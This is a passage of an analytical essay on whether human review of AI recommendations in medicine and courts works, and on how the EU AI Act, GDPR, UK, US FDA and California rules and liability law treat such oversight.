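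Even a moderate loss of skill could stop a reviewer from meeting the condition for useful review. Suppose a model errs in 10% of cases and the reviewer wrongly changes 4% of its correct answers. If she corrects 60% of the errors, review lowers the error rate from 10% to 7.6%. If her skill declines and she corrects only 30%, the error rate rises to 10.6%, slightly higher than without review. The hospital might not notice, because she would still sign off the same number of cases.

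In Kenya, by contrast, the share of visits that drew an initial red light fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as the officers learning to avoid errors. The officers may also have been learning to write notes that the software would not flag. Clinicians seem more likely to learn when they make a decision first and get comments on it than when they receive a finished answer. However, only a test without the software would show whether they had kept the skill. Hospitals could run such tests regularly, just as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand.

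### Does review legitimize bad software and shift the blame?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make flawed software easier to adopt because a human appears to stand behind each decision. Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that evidence.

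Human review sometimes works. People improved on the AI in the experiments where they were better at the task, and a doctor who knows that her patient has stopped taking a blood thinner can correct a recommendation made without that information. Removing the reviewer would leave any flaws in the software and take away someone who might notice them.

Both replies are sound, but neither defeats Green's proposal, because he asks for evidence that review works, not for its abolition. A hospital could supply that evidence by measuring how many errors its reviewers correct and how many correct answers they change to wrong ones. A hospital that has never measured this has no grounds for telling patients that human review makes the software safe.

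In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish objects that when an automated system fails, the human in it absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447. The same could happen to the physicians who oversee a system like g-AMIE. They would be accountable for every diagnosis, although physicians' edits seldom improved one in the experiment.

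The usual reply is that somebody has to answer to the patient, and that people check more carefully when they are responsible for the result. The *Ayinde* case supports this. A few minutes' searching would have exposed the five invented decisions, so it seems fair that the barrister and the law centre had to pay. It would be much less fair to blame a doctor who had one minute to approve a plan and didn't notice that the software had left out a test. Blame should depend on whether she could realistically have caught the error with the time, information and authority she had. If she could not, the hospital that designed her job or the company that sold the software should be held responsible.

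An argument graph could make that easier to decide, because it records what the doctor could have seen. The record could also be used unfairly against her. For example, the hospital could point out that the decisive objection was on her screen, even if it was in the 61st of 73 boxes.

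## What the law requires of oversight, explanation and contest

Several laws now require a person to check software recommendations, and others let a patient or litigant ask for reasons or challenge the decision. Most of these laws rely on claim 5, that a qualified reviewer with the power to reject a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The trials with doctors show that reviewers often don't notice, so an organisation can obey the law and still have reviewers who miss serious errors.

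### Three legal ideas and who holds them

An organisation that sells or uses the software has a duty of oversight, so it must make sure that somebody, such as a doctor, can monitor the software and overrule it. The person affected by a decision has a right to an explanation and a right to contest, so they can ask how the decision came about and demand that someone reconsider it.

Designers of argument graphs use "contest" in a different sense, to mean that a reviewer edits the graph. A doctor's ability to correct the software does not let her patient challenge the decision. She might correct three arguments in the graph and then prescribe drug X to a patient who never learns that software was involved.

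The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020) that to challenge a diagnosis software helped to make, a patient needs to know how the system used her data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the software and the professionals divided the work. If software rated her mole harmless, for example, she could use this information to object that the photograph was out of focus, that the developers tested the system mainly on lighter skin, that it misses too many melanomas, or that no doctor looked at the mole.

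She would learn little of this from an argument graph, which contains reasons for and against a diagnosis but not the system's error rate or how long the doctor spent on her case. Many patients could not interpret an error rate themselves, though they could show it to another doctor. Ploug and Holm's proposal is an ethical argument and goes further than most current law.

### What the EU AI Act requires for reviewers

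The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital or court would usually be the deployer.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* reproduces the rule on information. Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate, and the measures for human oversight. This would fill one gap in argument graphs. A graph doesn't show how accurate the system behind it is, but the provider would have to tell the hospital.

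Article 13 does not require software to explain each recommendation. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A system that gives answers without explanations might therefore comply if its documentation is thorough. A readable graph would not make a system compliant if it came with no accuracy figures.

The rule on oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must supply them in a way that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

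- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not mention time, but a doctor with one minute per case can do little with her authority.

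Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since flawed recommendations lowered the scores of even the specially trained doctors in the Lahore trial. Article 14 does not specifically require a tool that marks doubtful recommendations, like the traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested.

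Regulators would also struggle to decide whether oversight is good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Training is no easier to enforce, because since the 2026 amendments organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

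Article 14 of the AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The Act doesn't require a second reviewer for a diagnosis or a draft judgment.

### Which medical and judicial systems are high-risk

Medical software can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, an AI system qualifies this way if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before it goes on sale. European device rules require such an assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. If a company sold ArgEval to hospitals for choosing brain-tumour treatments, it would very probably be high-risk. The AI Act's duties would then apply in addition to the device rules, as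 *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains.

Other medical uses are high-risk because they appear in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list includes emergency patient triage and setting prices for health insurance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission also gives the example of software that evaluates who is eligible for a public screening programme.

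These rules may not cover a doctor who types a case into a general chatbot. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intended, so a chatbot that nobody markets for medicine is probably not a medical device, even if it gives the same advice as a product that is. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

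For courts, Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Drafting all or part of a judgment from the case file | Transcribing a hearing |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts and suggesting how they apply | Searching a public database of judgments |
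| Preparing text for a decision from the results of similar cases | Checking a judge's finished draft for factual questions it missed |

An argument graph that recommended how a judge should decide would clearly be high-risk. The draft checker avoids that classification because it reviews work the judge has already done, provided it doesn't suggest answers to the questions it finds. As with the AI Consult tool in Kenya, the person decides first and then sees the software's comments. The rules are therefore less demanding for a design that gives the judge no recommended result to defer to.

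The same category does not cover a research tool that a law firm uses for its own clients, although an invented precedent can harm them too. These clients depend instead on the courts' rules about checking citations. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and the final version may differ.

### When the duties begin

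Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including systems used in triage and by judges, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for medical devices and other regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

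A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are identical copies supplied later. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A court could therefore start using an exempt drafting assistant in 2027 and have no duty under Article 14 for nearly three years.

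Diagnostic software could also face lighter duties. The amended Act lets the Commission limit several articles, including 13 and 14, where product laws already provide equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. For now, medical devices remain within the high-risk rules, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes.

### The patient's and litigant's right to an explanation

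The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a person's right to have a deployer explain an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

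Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out most diagnostic software because it is classed as high-risk as a medical device. A patient given low priority by triage software could use Article 86, as could a litigant whose judge relied on an AI system's draft, but a cancer patient whose doctor followed ArgEval's ranking of treatments probably couldn't.

The start date of Article 86 is also unclear. The 2026 delay covers only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is in a later chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026. But the delay does cover the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a hospital could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system and owes no explanation.

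Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but no right to contest the decision. The power to have a decision reconsidered has to come from another law. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC is a European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the right to explanation. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), an Austrian government manual, similarly states that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

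An argument graph could supply part of the explanation, since it shows how the software reached its recommendation. It would not show why the doctor or judge accepted that recommendation unless she had recorded her reasons.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent, with tighter limits if the decision uses health data. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

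If a doctor really makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, because the decision is not solely automated. A hospital could therefore try to avoid the article by having a doctor sign every recommendation. European data-protection authorities have said in guidelines that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know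 how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would not have to tell them.

The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that follows software almost automatically, although the case concerned credit and courts might treat medicine differently. A high rate of agreement would not prove that a hospital does this, because even a careful doctor will usually agree with an accurate model. A court would need to know what happened when the doctor had reason to disagree.

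In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or court, which decides what the customer can see.

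"Actually applied" in effect requires explanations to be faithful, which counts against the reasons that chatbots write. Systems like ArgEval are better able to meet this requirement. Software could change one entry on a patient's form, recalculate the ranking, and report that surgery would have come first if her Karnofsky score had been 70 instead of 40. That would be more useful to her than the formula or the full graph, though it would not reveal an argument that the model never wrote.

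AlgoSoc suggests that this GDPR right will overshadow Article 86, which applies only where no other EU law provides the same explanation. The GDPR rules may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict, for example, a person's health or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can specify in regulations which kinds of involvement qualify.

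The Act permits more automated decisions than the old rule did, but keeps stricter limits on those that use health data. In return, organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Requiring meaningful involvement is better than counting signatures, because a clerk who approves recommendations without reading them should fail the test. But a reviewer can be meaningfully involved and still do harm. The physicians who oversaw Google's g-AMIE surely met that standard, yet their edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

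### American rules for clinical software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision, work with medical information, and not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

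The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained this condition in guidance in 2022. It advised developers to describe the software's logic and evidence in plain language, and to point out missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA also warned that the risk of automation bias is greater when software gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, and when the professional has to decide quickly.

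The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues somewhat supports the warning about speed. The warning about single answers looks weaker, because radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong first diagnoses more often when they saw a list. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on single answers, saying it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

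An argument graph seems well suited to qualifying for the exemption because it is designed to show the basis of a recommendation, but a doctor cannot review the basis of a 0.9 score that has no source. Even with good sources, the exemption depends on what the software enables her to do, whether or not she does it. Physicians who used CORA could read every passage it cited, yet they often gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

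Under this rule, a convincing explanation may help software avoid the FDA's checks on its accuracy while making doctors less likely to notice its errors. The exemption is defensible because requiring approval for every program that looks up a guideline would delay useful, low-risk tools. A better compromise might be to ask developers who rely on the exemption for evidence that professionals reject wrong recommendations when they see the software's reasons.

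### Insurance decisions in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

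ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software that flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If the figure is right, doctors approved every rejection but can have reviewed almost none of the claims, which is what an oversight rule has to prevent.

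SB 1120 makes that practice unlawful in California because it requires reviewers to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. It sets no minimum time for a review. Under separate rules, Californians can challenge an insurer's refusal of care as unnecessary by asking for an independent medical review.

### What a compliance record can show

An organisation could produce records to show that it had followed each of these rules:

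| Rule | Claim it mainly relies on | Record of compliance | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | 2 | Instructions with accuracy figures and known limits | Whether reviewers can use them to judge a particular case |
| AI Act, Article 14 | 5 | Design documents, training records, logs of overrides | Whether the overrides were right and which errors nobody noticed |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 1 | A copy of the explanation | Whether it was faithful and the decision was sound |
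| GDPR, Article 22 | 1 and 5 | The explanation, the challenge and the human's response | Whether the second look was independent |
| UK test | 5 | The reviewer's role, authority and notes | Whether her involvement improved decisions |
| US software exemption | 2 and 5 | The reasons and sources on display | Whether anyone checked them |
| SB 1120 | 4 and 5 | A professional's decision and the documents she considered | Whether she read them and decided correctly |

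Article 14 and SB 1120 also depend on a simple form of claim 3, because a reviewer's rejection of a recommendation must take effect. An override button guarantees that it does. None of the rules specifies how a recommendation must respond to an edited argument.

All of them rest on claim 6, that decisions are safer with a human involved, but these records can reveal poor review much more easily than they can confirm good review. An average review time of 1.2 seconds shows that nobody reviewed the claims, but reviewers who average ten minutes may still catch no errors. A target for overrides would be worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting good advice.

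SB 1120 comes closest to requiring useful evidence. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance, use and outcomes, and open the software to inspection. An inspector could ask independent doctors to decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the software's output or the insurer's decision. Comparing the doctors' decisions with the software's output and the insurer's decisions would show how many of the software's errors the insurer's reviewers corrected and how many new errors they introduced.

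### Who pays when the advice is wrong

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to show that the care fell below the professional standard and caused the injury. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to doctors who follow or reject a machine's advice. A doctor who gives an unusual dose because the software recommended it risks liability if the patient is harmed. If she gives the standard dose instead, she is probably not liable, even if the unusual dose would have saved the patient.

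The law as they describe it therefore encourages doctors to use software to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients when an unusual recommendation is wrong, but it also discourages doctors from following one that is right. The incentive may weaken as AI becomes part of normal practice, because ignoring its recommendations could then fall below the standard of care.

Jurors may judge doctors somewhat differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed. The software had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. When the software recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had followed it. When it recommended non-standard care,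 rejecting the advice gave her no similar protection. Doctors therefore seem to gain most from following software when it recommends standard care.

More recently, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 people a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the bleed, compared with about 56% when there had been no AI and 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too.

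Participants in both experiments read short descriptions, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. Even so, a doctor who knew of these results would have a reason to defer to the software. Rejecting its advice when it is correct looks bad in court, while making the same mistake as the software may do her no extra damage. An argument graph might increase this pressure, because it would record the exact reason she dismissed.

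Keeping the system's error rates with the record might reduce it. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Rejecting an alert is easier to defend if most of the AI's alerts are false alarms. Article 13 would require providers of high-risk systems to supply accuracy figures, so the hospital should have them.

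Manufacturers can be liable as well as doctors. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The claimant must still prove the defect, although courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect. In the United States, makers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. Courts have not settled whether this rule extends to software that recommends treatments. If it does, having a doctor review the recommendations would protect the manufacturer, whether or not it also protected the patient.

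A client who loses her case because her lawyer negligently relied on a model can sue the lawyer, separately from any penalty the court imposes. Judges are generally immune from such suits, so a litigant whose judge adopted a bad recommendation would have to appeal. She may not know she has grounds to appeal unless the court tells her it used a model.
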